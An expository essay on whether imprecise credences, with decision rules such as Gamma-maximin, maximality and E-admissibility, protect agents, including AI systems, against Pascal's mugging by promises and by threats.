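# Imprecise Credences as a Defense Against Pascal's Mugging in AI Agents

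## Pascal's mugging, sets of probabilities and the rules for choosing with them

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger claims extraordinary powers, with almost no evidence, and asks for something small. The stranger promises an enormous reward if the victim agrees, or threatens an enormous harm if the victim refuses. Many people find it absurd to agree, but an agent that weighs each outcome by its probability will do so, because a large enough reward or harm makes up for any fixed probability above zero.

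Philosophers have proposed several repairs, one of which is to give the agent imprecise credences. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An agent with imprecise credences represents the probability that the stranger is honest with a range of numbers, or with a set of probability functions, rather than a single number. It then chooses by a rule made for such sets.

Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that anyone who gives God's existence some positive probability should wager on God, since the possible reward is infinite. Critics of the Wager have often objected to its use of infinite values, which cause mathematical problems of their own, but every quantity in the mugging is finite.

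### Expected utility and the mugger's offer

Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should maximize expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone who values each dollar equally, the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the theory requires taking the bet.

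Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, named the mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

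Yudkowsky had in mind a reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that assigns each hypothesis a starting probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the probability. The stranger's story needs a fairly long program, so its probability is very small. But a short program can specify a huge number, so the number of lives at stake can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. The reasoner also cannot count on the opposite possibility, that paying causes the deaths, to cancel this out. Unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

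A person who reached this result would probably dismiss it as absurd and keep the five dollars. Yudkowsky worried that an AI has no separate sense of the ridiculous with which to check its program, because "An AI is its code." If that code maximizes expected utility, a threat as absurd as the mugger's could outweigh the fate of the Earth in the AI's decisions. Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses that require huge computations, but he noted that the same penalty would favor the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, and his post ends without a solution.

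The version most philosophers discuss comes from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger first offers money. Pascal gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that a stranger would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal still refuses, with good reason, because the probability that the mugger will keep the promise falls as the promised amount grows. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to hand over 20,000 livres than 100.

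The mugger then offers happy life instead of money. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of it, and asks how likely it is that he has such powers and will use them to honor any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, before the mugger has named a figure. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. Pascal's expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, compared with the one day his wallet is worth, so he hands it over.

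Pascal commits to one probability for every promise before hearing how large the promise will be, so he can't lower it for a larger reward. He has also admitted that his utility function is unbounded, with twice as many happy days always twice as good, and that he has no aversion to risk and doesn't discount the future. The arithmetic is correct given these commitments.

Bostrom's case is a promise mugging, in which paying an amount c brings a reward V if the mugger's claim is true. With a single credence p in that claim, the expected gain from paying is pV − c, so the agent pays whenever V is greater than c/p. Some finite V is large enough however small p is. Yudkowsky's case is a threat mugging, in which refusing to pay c brings a harm L if the claim is true. The calculation is the same, with L in place of V.

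### Fanaticism

Pascal's mugging is an instance of fanaticism, the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than any positive chance, however small, of some large enough good. An agent that maximizes an unbounded utility function must be fanatical. If the sure good has utility u, winning nothing has utility zero and the chance of winning the prize is p, the agent prefers the gamble whenever the prize has a utility above u/p. In a moral example from Hájek and Jackson, one donation will certainly save 1,000 people from malaria, while another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion people from a catastrophe. The second saves 100,000 lives in expectation, and the fanatic prefers it.

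A fanatical agent can face the same problem without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson point out that there is some probability that a random person in a stadium would repay the gift of a wallet as lavishly as Bostrom's mugger promises to, and likewise for the person in the next seat. A stranger might also respond to the gift by inflicting many days of misery. If the agent takes all of these possibilities seriously, it is hard to see what expected value it should assign to giving away the wallet.

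Not everyone treats this as a refutation. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be defended in their full generality. Some long shots also seem worth taking. In a case that Hájek and Jackson borrow from Kaczmarek, a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and will release it in exchange for a wallet if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, yet paying seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the mugger. Hájek and Jackson doubt that any cutoff for negligible probabilities would sort the two cases correctly.

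Imprecise credences suggest a different way to sort probabilities, by how much evidence supports them. Weather records help a forecaster estimate the chance of snow. Pascal has no comparable evidence about the Seventh Dimension, and he gives the figure of one in 10 quadrillion only because he is asked for one. His mistake may have been to give a precise probability at all.

### Why hold a range instead of a number

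*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the best-known example of evidence that does not support any particular probability. A stranger on the street pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no obvious symmetry to use in estimating the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. An estimate of 54% looks no better than 18% or 91%. One might instead give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

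Several philosophers and statisticians hold that a range of probabilities is the correct response, and Elga quotes four of them. James Joyce holds that imprecise credences are the proper response to unspecific evidence. Isaac Levi held that a refusal to name a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary. Scott Sturgeon held that an attitude should be no sharper than the evidence behind it, and Peter Walley regarded lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. On this view, more computing power would not remove the imprecision, because the evidence is incomplete. The argument therefore applies to an ideal reasoner or a well-built machine as much as to a person.

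Joyce also distinguishes two defects in evidence, as Neiva explains in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*. Evidence is incomplete when it does not help to tell a claim apart from its rivals, and ambiguous when it supports the claim to different degrees on different reasonable readings. The mugger's evidence arguably has both defects. Nobody has a record of past Operators, and the mugger cites a pale face and black clothes as telltale signs, but it is unclear how much these should change a listener's confidence.

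A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it, which seems to matter for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair, which has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with an untossed coin of unknown bias. A precise reasoner may well give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases, despite having a great deal of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives, since one more toss will barely change the first probability but may change the second a lot. That is true, but it does not explain why someone might prefer to bet on the fair coin today.

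A precise agent also has a problem declining to bet. If one side of a bet has an expected value of e for the agent, the other side has an expected value of −e, so at least one side is always acceptable. The agent cannot suspend judgment and decline both sides. Pascal is in this position once he has given a probability of one in 10 quadrillion.

Elga uses the toothpaste example to introduce a view he rejects. He argues that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences. His reason is that he finds no acceptable account of how imprecise credences should guide a series of choices. The case for imprecise credences therefore depends in part on the rules for choosing with them.

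### Credal sets, and lower and upper values

Defenders of imprecision usually represent a state of belief by a set of probability functions, called a credal set or sometimes a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of it as a committee whose members each have a complete set of precise opinions. The agent believes whatever all the members agree on. For example, if every function in the set gives rain a higher probability than snow, the agent is more confident of rain than of snow.

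The lower probability of a claim, l, is the smallest probability that any function in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability, u, is the largest. In Elga's example, l is 10% and u is 80%. When every function assigns the claim the same probability, as with a fair coin, l and u are equal and the claim has a known chance. The lower probability of a claim and the upper probability of its negation sum to one, so an agent that gives toothpaste a probability of at least 10% gives anything other than toothpaste at most 90%.

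Each function p in the credal set P gives an option o an ordinary expected utility, written Eₚ(o). The lowest of these values is the option's lower expectation, and the highest is its upper expectation. Authors commonly require the credal set to be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). In simple finite cases, closure ensures that some functions in the set attain the lowest and highest values.

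A set of probability functions contains more information than the intervals derived from it. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may give both heads and tails the interval from 0 to 1. In every function in the set, the probabilities of heads and tails add up to one, but the two intervals alone do not show this.

### The rules for choosing

With a single probability function, the best option is simply the one with the highest expected utility. With many functions, the best option under one may be a poor option under another, and theorists disagree about what to do then. Three rules matter most for the muggings. For an option o in a menu of options O:

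- Gamma-maximin: o is permissible if and only if min Eₚ(o) ≥ min Eₚ(o′) for every o′ in O, where each minimum runs over all p in P.
- Maximality: o is permissible if and only if there is no o′ in O such that Eₚ(o′) > Eₚ(o) for every p in P.
- E-admissibility: o is permissible if and only if there is some p in P such that Eₚ(o) ≥ Eₚ(o′) for every o′ in O.

Gamma-maximin, the cautious rule, ranks options by their lower expectations, as if an opponent would pick the least favorable probability function after seeing the agent's choice. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studies learning agents that choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, applies the rule to an urn of unknown composition. A ticket that pays 100 if a red ball is drawn is worth 100 times the lowest probability of red, and a ticket that pays 100 if the ball is not red is worth 100 times the lowest probability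 of that outcome. If the agent is uncertain about the mixture, the two values add up to less than 100.

This kind of caution fits a well-known pattern in human choices, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function can justify both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Gamma-maximin can, because for a prize of 1 the lower expectation is 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two reasons the evidence is not conclusive: some experiments find the pattern less often than its reputation suggests,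 and people may just suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

Maximality and E-admissibility are permissive rules. Maximality removes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every probability function in the set. E-admissibility is stricter, because at least one function must rank the option first, or tied for first, among all the options. The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* notes that the two rules differ only in the order of the quantifiers. They always agree when there are just two options, such as paying and refusing, because an option that the other doesn't beat under every function must come first or tie for first under at least one.

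Two other rules appear often in the literature. Under minimax regret, the agent works out how far each option's expectation falls short of the best option's under each probability function in the set, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under the Hurwicz rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest weighted average of lower and upper expectations, where the weight expresses how pessimistic the agent is.

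### Two lottery tickets

A choice between two free lottery tickets, from Duncan's *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* (2003), illustrates the rules. Ticket A pays $3,000 if it wins, and you know only that its chance of winning is between 0 and 2/3. Ticket B pays $5,997 if it wins, and you know only that its chance is between 1/3 and 1. The expected value of A therefore ranges from $0 to $2,000, and that of B from $1,999 to $5,997.

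Gamma-maximin compares $0 with $1,999 and selects B. The Hurwicz rule also selects B, whatever the weight, because B has both the higher lower expectation and the higher upper expectation. Minimax regret agrees. If the two chances can vary independently, the worst case for someone holding B is that A wins with chance 2/3 and B with chance 1/3, which leaves B $1 behind. The worst case for someone holding A is a chance of 0 for A and 1 for B, a shortfall of $5,997. (Duncan gives the second figure as $1,999, but the verdict is the same.)

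Maximality and E-admissibility permit either ticket, because A is ahead by a dollar under the probability function that gives B its worst case, and one such function is enough to make A permissible. Duncan thinks B is plainly the rational choice. He uses the example against a rule from the philosopher Alan Hájek that compares whole intervals and calls the choice indeterminate whenever they overlap. Maximality and E-admissibility are open to the same objection here.

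But the complaint depends on what the credal set contains. Suppose you also know that B's chance of winning is always exactly 1/3 higher than A's. The intervals are the same as before, but B is now ahead by at least $1,999 under every probability function in the set, so both rules require B. Hájek's rule still does not require B, because $2,000 is more than $1,999. Which probabilities can vary independently will also matter for an agent facing a mugger.

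A third option is needed to separate maximality from E-admissibility. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, works through a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Three of the six options in his example are enough to show the difference:

| Option | Expectation at 28% heads | At 40% heads | At 70% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on tails, 0 on heads | 2.88 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
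| 3 on heads, 2 on tails | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 2.35 for certain | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Gamma-maximin selects the certain 2.35, because the other two could fall to 1.20 and 2.28. Maximality permits all three options, because none is better than another across the whole range. E-admissibility permits the tails bet and the mixed bet but forbids the certain payment, which is never the best of the three. The tails bet beats it when heads is unlikely, the mixed bet beats it when heads is likely, and both beat it in between. Gamma-maximin can therefore select an option that does not maximize expected value under any probability function in the agent's credal set.

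Caution has other drawbacks. Troffaes notes that Gamma-maximin reduces to comparing worst outcomes when the agent knows nothing at all about the probabilities. Duncan shows that this can lead to bad choices. One lottery pays $100 if a red ball comes up and $200 otherwise, and another pays $99 if it is red and $10,000 otherwise. Comparing worst outcomes favors the first lottery because its worst payout is $1 higher, even though the second pays $9,800 more if the ball isn't red.

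The permissive rules avoid this, but they may leave the agent with many permissible options and no way to choose among them. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) addresses this problem with rules that return at most a fixed number of options. An agent that must act needs some such additional rule, and its response to a mugger may then depend on that rule as much as on the credal set.

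An agent can also use these rules to choose which decision rule to adopt. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* considers an agent that must pick a rule before it knows which decision it will face. The agent's credence in one of two possible states runs from 30% to 40%, and every menu of three options, with payoffs between zero and some maximum, is equally likely. An agent that makes this choice using Gamma-maximin, maximality, E-admissibility or the Hurwicz rule would favor ordinary expected utility, with a credence of exactly 35%, over the rule it used to choose. This result is awkward for anyone who adopts one of these rules as a general policy. It is less relevant to muggings, where payoffs have no such maximum and the outcomes that matter are far from evenly spread.

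### The hope behind the defense

These rules are appealing in Pascal's mugging because they let an agent refuse the mugger if the lower end of its probability interval is low enough. In 2000 Hájek argued that if a person may hold an imprecise credence in God's existence that includes zero, then Pascal's Wager fails to show that rationality requires wagering. Similarly, if l is the lower probability that the mugger will deliver, the lower expectation of handing over the wallet in Bostrom's story is l × 10¹⁸ − 1 happy days, and that of keeping it is 0. When l is zero, handing over the wallet has a lower expectation of −1, so Gamma-maximin refuses. It also refuses this offer when l is positive but below 10⁻¹⁸. Pascal would therefore not have to declare the mugger's story impossible, only to allow that its probability might be below 10⁻¹⁸. In the case of God, however, both Duncan and Neiva deny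 that a rational person's interval may extend to zero.

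## A mugger who promises a reward

In a promise mugging such as Bostrom's, paying has an expected utility of pV − c under a function that assigns probability p to the mugger's claim, and refusing has an expected utility of 0 under every function. Suppose that the agent's credal set contains every p from l to u inclusive, and that the agent fixes these probabilities before hearing how large V is, as Pascal does.

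### When each rule requires payment

The value of pV − c rises with p, so paying has a lower expectation of lV − c and an upper expectation of uV − c. These two numbers determine every rule's verdict.

Gamma-maximin requires the agent to pay when lV is greater than c and to refuse when lV is less than c, and it permits either when the two are equal. The upper probability doesn't affect the choice. When the mugger promises a reward, a Gamma-maximin agent therefore behaves exactly like an expected utility maximizer with a precise credence of l.

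Maximality forbids refusing only if paying is better under every function in the set. The function at l is the least favorable to paying, so this happens only when lV is greater than c. Maximality forbids paying only if refusing is better even under the function at u, which happens when uV is less than c. Otherwise, it permits both options.

E-admissibility gives the same verdicts, because paying and refusing each have only one rival, and the two rules then apply the same test.

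The rules can also be stated as thresholds for the size of the prize. Every rule requires the agent to refuse if the prize is below c/u and to pay if it is above c/l. Between the two, Gamma-maximin requires refusal and the permissive rules allow either choice. The upper threshold is u/l times the lower one, and both equal c/p for an agent with a precise credence p.

### Pascal's offer with an interval

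Suppose Pascal replaces his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ with the interval from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴. If his wallet is worth one happy day, the thresholds are 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰ days. The table applies the rules to four promises.

| Promise (days) | lV | uV | Gamma-maximin | Maximality and E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.0001 | 100 | Refuse | Either |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.01 | 10,000 | Refuse | Either |
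| 10²¹ | 10 | 10,000,000 | Pay | Pay |

The mugger's final offer of 10¹⁸ days has a lower value of 0.01 days, less than the 1 day Pascal would give up with his wallet, so under Gamma-maximin he refuses. Under the permissive rules he may keep the wallet or hand it over, because the offer is worth up to 10,000 days under the functions near the top of his interval.

But the mugger can promise more. At 10²¹ days, lV is 10 and all the rules require Pascal to pay. If l were smaller, say 10⁻⁵⁰, the mugger would have to promise more than 10⁵⁰ days, which is still tiny compared with the numbers in Yudkowsky's version. For any fixed l above zero, a large enough promise makes all three rules require Pascal to pay, just as it would if his credence were precise. The interval protects Pascal from some offers that he would have accepted with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, but so would a lower precise credence.

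This assumes that l stays the same as the promise grows. An agent might reasonably lower l for larger promises, but that is a separate question from what the rules imply for a fixed interval.

### A lower probability of zero

When l is zero, by contrast, paying has a lower expectation of −c however large V is, so Gamma-maximin requires refusing every promise. Maximality and E-admissibility never require paying, because refusing always has the higher expectation under the function that assigns zero probability to the reward, but they permit it once uV is greater than c. If u is 10⁻¹⁴, a promise of more than 10¹⁴ days makes handing over the wallet permissible.

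The permissive rules help if the problem was that rationality seemed to compel Pascal to pay, but not if paying seemed irrational in itself, because they still permit him to pay. Whether the mugger succeeds then depends on the upper probability and on whatever leads an agent to pay or refuse when both are permitted.

Gamma-maximin does imply that paying is a mistake, but this verdict doesn't depend on u, so evidence that raises only the upper probability can't change it. Suppose a stranger promises 1,000 times the cost, and the agent's interval for the stranger's honesty runs from 0 to 90%. The expected gain could be as high as 899c, but an agent using Gamma-maximin would still refuse, just as it would refuse the same offer from an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

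The size of the prize makes no difference either, which leads to another odd result. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* compares two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first bet is at least as good whatever the coin's bias, but Gamma-maximin permits either because both have a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of £1.

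Something similar can happen in a mugging if the mugger has already taken the wallet and asks Pascal whether he would like 10¹⁸ or 10²¹ days in return. When l is zero, both answers have a lower expectation of −1, so Gamma-maximin permits the smaller prize. Maximality and E-admissibility also permit it, because the two answers tie when p is zero. Troffaes and Bradley avoid such cases by first discarding any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Pascal must then choose the larger prize, but the original choice between paying and refusing is unaffected, because each option is better under some function.

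### Paying part of the price

Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different choices once there is a third option. Suppose l is zero and uV is 2c. With Bostrom's prize of 10¹⁸ days and a wallet worth one day, u is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The mugger also offers a smaller deal, in which Pascal hands over 40% of the wallet for 30% of the prize. The smaller deal's expected utility is 0.3pV − 0.4c.

| Option | When pV = 0 | When pV = c | When pV = 2c |
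|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | −c | 0 | c |
| Pay 40% for 30% of the prize | −0.4c | −0.1c | 0.2c |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial payment is better than refusing only when pV is above about 1.33c, and better than paying in full only when pV is below about 0.86c. No value of p meets both conditions, so the partial payment is not the best option under any function in the set. E-admissibility therefore rules it out.

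Maximality permits the partial payment because neither alternative beats it across the whole set. The partial payment loses less than paying in full if the mugger is lying, and it has a higher expectation than refusing at the top of the interval. Under gamma-maximin the agent refuses, since the lower expectations are −c for paying in full, −0.4c for the partial payment and 0 for refusing.

The smaller deal can have far worse terms than this. Suppose u is 10⁻¹⁴, the prize is 10¹⁸ days, and the mugger asks for 99% of the wallet in return for 1% of the prize. At the top of the interval, the deal has an expected gain of about 99 days, so refusing does not always beat it. If the mugger is lying, the deal costs slightly less than paying in full, so paying in full does not always beat it either. Maximality therefore permits Pascal to give up 99% of the prize to save 1% of the cost. For any fixed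 terms of this kind, a large enough V makes the bad deal permissible under maximality when l is zero.

### What a random choice can do

Pascal could take a partial risk in a better way by using a random device to pay in full with a known probability of 30% and refuse otherwise. The expected utility of this plan is 0.3(pV − c). Compared with the deal that costs 40% of the wallet, it offers the same expected share of the prize and costs 0.1c less in expectation, whatever the value of p. Paying in full with any probability between 20% and 40% would beat the partial payment under every function in the set.

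Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that this always happens when the number of possible states is finite, payoffs stay within fixed limits, and the credal set is convex and closed. Under these conditions, if an option is not best under any function in the set, some random mixture of the options that are best under at least one function has a higher expected utility than that option under every function. Any single mugging with a finite prize can meet these conditions.

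Maximality and E-admissibility therefore agree when the menu is closed and includes every mixture. The mixture is then an option on the menu that beats the bad option under every function, so maximality forbids the bad option too. Schervish and colleagues credit this result to Peter Walley. Troffaes's coin example is another illustration. Choosing the tails bet with 20% probability and the mixed bet with 80% probability has an expected value of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias, which is better than the certain 2.35 that Gamma-maximin selects from the original menu.

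The requirement that the set be closed affects which options are permitted. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states and three options. The first option pays 0.2 for certain, the second pays 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, and the third loses 1.8 in state 1 but pays 1.2 in state 2 and 0.2 in state 3. Their credal set leaves out part of its own boundary. The third option is not best under any function in the set, but no mixture of the other two beats it under every function. Maximality therefore permits the third option, even when Pascal-style randomizing is available, while E-admissibility rules it out.

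If we add a probability function that assigns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to the three states, the third option ties for best under that function and becomes E-admissible. The same options remain maximal. A rule that compares options two at a time can therefore give the same result for two credal sets when E-admissibility gives different results.

Gamma-maximin is less sensitive still, because it gives the same result whether or not a set includes its boundary. Suppose the chances of the mugger's honesty in Pascal's set are all above 10⁻¹⁸ but come arbitrarily close to it. For a promise of 10¹⁸ days, paying is better than refusing under every function in the set. But the lower expectation of paying is 0, the same as that of refusing, so Gamma-maximin treats the two as equal. Schervish and colleagues therefore use the rule only with closed sets.

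All three rules do pass one familiar test of rationality. Schervish and colleagues call a bet favorable if a rule requires the agent to take it when the only alternative is not betting. They prove that under each rule, no finite collection of favorable bets can add up to a certain loss. If one did, at least one of its bets would have a negative expected value under some function in the set, and none of the rules would require that bet. The proof does not cover bets that a rule permits but does not require, such as most of the promises to Pascal under the permissive rules.

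### Levi's case for E-admissibility

The partial payment seems to favor E-admissibility, and Isaac Levi, who co-wrote that proof, had already argued for the rule on similar grounds. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he considers an agent whose probability for a claim could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can bet on the claim, bet against it, or do neither. Each bet wins $55 if it is right and loses $45 if it is wrong.

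If the claim has probability x, the expected values of the two bets are 100x − 45 and 55 − 100x. They add up to $10, so at least one bet is worth $5 or more. Declining is never best, so E-admissibility forbids it. Levi then changes the payoffs so that each bet wins $45 or loses $55. Both bets now have negative expected values when x is strictly between 0.45 and 0.55, so declining is best in that range. E-admissibility permits all three options in this version.

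Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because no option beats another for every x. Levi objects that maximality ignores an important difference between the versions. In the $55 version, the agent knows that one of the bets is better than declining, but not which one. Levi holds that an agent should choose an option only if it is best under some probability function the agent has not ruled out. He compares this with belief, where one should not accept a claim one has already ruled out as impossible.

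His objection to choosing by lower expectation, as Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had proposed, is stronger, since that rule *requires* declining in both versions. In the $55 version, an agent could toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take and have an expected gain of $5 whatever the value of x. Gamma-maximin would require the coin toss if the only alternative were declining, but it requires declining when the options are the two bets and declining.

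Walley was willing to assume that agents can always randomize, which would remove the dispute with maximality. Levi replies that menus rarely contain every mixture. If they always did, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Pascal could probably find a coin or a die in the alley, and he would then have no reason under either rule to accept the partial payment. The disagreement matters more when something prevents him from randomizing.

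Levi also notes that an interval may represent either a precise credence that the agent cannot identify exactly or the absence of any precise credence. On the first reading, an agent that refuses 10¹⁸ days is committed to a credence of at most 10⁻¹⁸ in the mugger's claim and should act on that credence in other decisions. On the second, refusing carries no such commitment. The defense against the mugger relies on the second reading, because on the first the agent still has a single credence that the mugger can exploit.

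### What E-admissibility gives up

Bradley prefers maximality. His main complaint about E-admissibility is that it violates union consistency, the condition that an option acceptable on each of two menus should remain acceptable when the menus are combined. For example, someone who would be happy with steak when the alternative is fish, and also when the alternative is chicken, should be happy with steak when all three are available.

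The partial payment violates this condition. If Pascal can only pay in part or refuse, E-admissibility permits the partial payment because it is better at the top of the interval. If he can only pay in part or in full, E-admissibility permits the partial payment because it is better at the bottom. But if he has all three options, E-admissibility forbids it. Levi accepts such patterns as a natural result of having no single probability function. That seems right in this case, since when Pascal has all three options, one of the others is always better than paying in part, even if he cannot tell which.

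Bradley treats maximality as a way to rule out some bad options, and does not think that everything it permits is reasonable. He argues that every stricter rule he considers has some flaw. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives a set of conditions that exactly characterizes each of the two rules, so one can also compare the rules by asking which conditions are more plausible.

Levi allows, but does not require, an agent to break ties among E-admissible options by picking the one with the highest lower expectation. In the simple mugging with l at zero, Pascal refuses under this tie-break, as he does under Gamma-maximin. But Bradley points out that, with this tie-break, adding an option can reverse the agent's choice between two existing ones, even if the agent does not take the new option.

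A mugger could exploit this. Suppose Pascal's interval for p, the probability that the mugger is honest, runs from 0 to 10⁻¹⁴, and the prize is 10¹⁸ days. An accomplice offers an alternative bet in which Pascal gains half a happy day if the mugger is lying and loses 4 × 10¹⁷ days if he is honest. Pascal may pay the mugger, take the accomplice's bet, or refuse both. Paying has a positive expected value when p is above 10⁻¹⁸, and the accomplice's bet does when p is below about 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁸. Under every function, at least one of them is therefore better than refusing, so refusing is no longer E-admissible.

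Of the two options left, paying has a lower expectation of −1 day and the accomplice's bet has a lower expectation of about −4,000 days. The tie-break selects paying, so the accomplice's offer leads Pascal to hand over his wallet even though he doesn't take the bet. An agent using Gamma-maximin would still refuse both offers. An agent that applied the same tie-break to the options that maximality permits would also refuse both, since, as Levi notes, those options always include the one with the highest lower expectation.

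## A mugger who threatens harm

Bostrom's mugger first threatens to shoot Pascal unless he hands over his wallet, and turns to promises only after Pascal points out that the mugger has no gun. If Pascal had used Gamma-maximin, the mugger would have done better to keep making threats. He could have threatened to harm Pascal with the powers he claims to have as an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, which don't require a gun.

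In a threat mugging, paying has an expected utility of −c under every function in the credal set, because the agent loses the wallet and nothing else happens. Refusing has an expected utility of −pL under a function that assigns probability p to the mugger's claim. Suppose again that the set contains every p from l to u, and that these limits don't depend on the size of the threat. Suppose also that nobody threatens an equal harm for paying, since such a threat might cancel the first.

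### The upper probability decides

The function at u is now the least favorable to refusing, so refusing has a lower expectation of −uL. Gamma-maximin requires the agent to pay when uL is greater than c and to refuse when uL is less than c. The agent therefore responds to threats like a precise agent with a credence of u, although it responds to promises like one with a credence of l.

Suppose the mugger threatens to take away 10¹⁵ happy days, the wallet is worth one day, and Pascal's credence interval for the threat runs from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴. With a precise credence of 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal would expect to lose 0.1 days by refusing, so he would keep the wallet. But with the interval, refusing has a lower expectation of −10 days and paying has a lower expectation of −1, so Gamma-maximin requires him to pay.

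Reducing l to zero doesn't help, because the lower expectation of refusing is still −10 days. Raising u lets a smaller threat succeed. With u at 10⁻¹⁴, the mugger must threaten more than 10¹⁴ days. If Pascal decides he knows too little about Operators to rule out a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, any threat above 10¹⁰ days is enough. Having less evidence therefore makes an agent easier to mug, although the case for imprecise credences was that a wider range suits such an agent. For any fixed u above zero, some finite threat will work.

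Maximality and E-admissibility give the same verdicts as they did for promises, with L in place of V. In the example, lL is 0.00001 days and uL is 10 days. The wallet is worth one day, which lies between them, so Pascal may hand it over or keep it.

### Why promises and threats differ

The payoffs in each state show where the asymmetry comes from:

| Option | If the mugger's claim is true | If it is false |
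|---|---|---|
| Promise: pay | V − c | −c |
| Promise: refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Threat: pay | −c | −c |
| Threat: refuse | −L | 0 |

If V equals L, adding L to both of the threat's payoffs in the "true" column turns the threat into the promise. The difference between the two options' payoffs stays the same, so in both muggings the expected utility of paying minus that of refusing is pL − c.

Maximality and E-admissibility depend only on such differences. As Troffaes explains, maximality takes the lower expectation of the difference between two options, while Gamma-maximin takes the lower expectation of each option and then compares them. The two options' worst cases may therefore come from different probability functions. In effect, Gamma-maximin penalizes whichever option has an uncertain value, which is paying in a promise mugging and refusing in a threat mugging.

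Adding the same amount in every state would not change Gamma-maximin's choice, because both lower expectations would rise equally, so the amount has to vary with the state. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2007) describes this in terms of "inevitable risk", the part of an outcome that the agent's choice cannot affect. The paper builds on the axiomatic approach of Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) to study agents that have no probabilities, which corresponds to an interval from 0 to 1.

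One of Puppe and Schlag's conditions, C-Independence, requires that an unavoidable risk not change the ranking of options if the risk is the same in every state. A stronger condition, Independence, requires this even when the risk varies by state. Puppe and Schlag prove that, among rules that meet several basic conditions, only maximin satisfies C-Independence and never lets a third option change the ranking of two others. Among the same rules, only minimax regret satisfies Independence and a weaker condition on third options. Both results assume that the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap.

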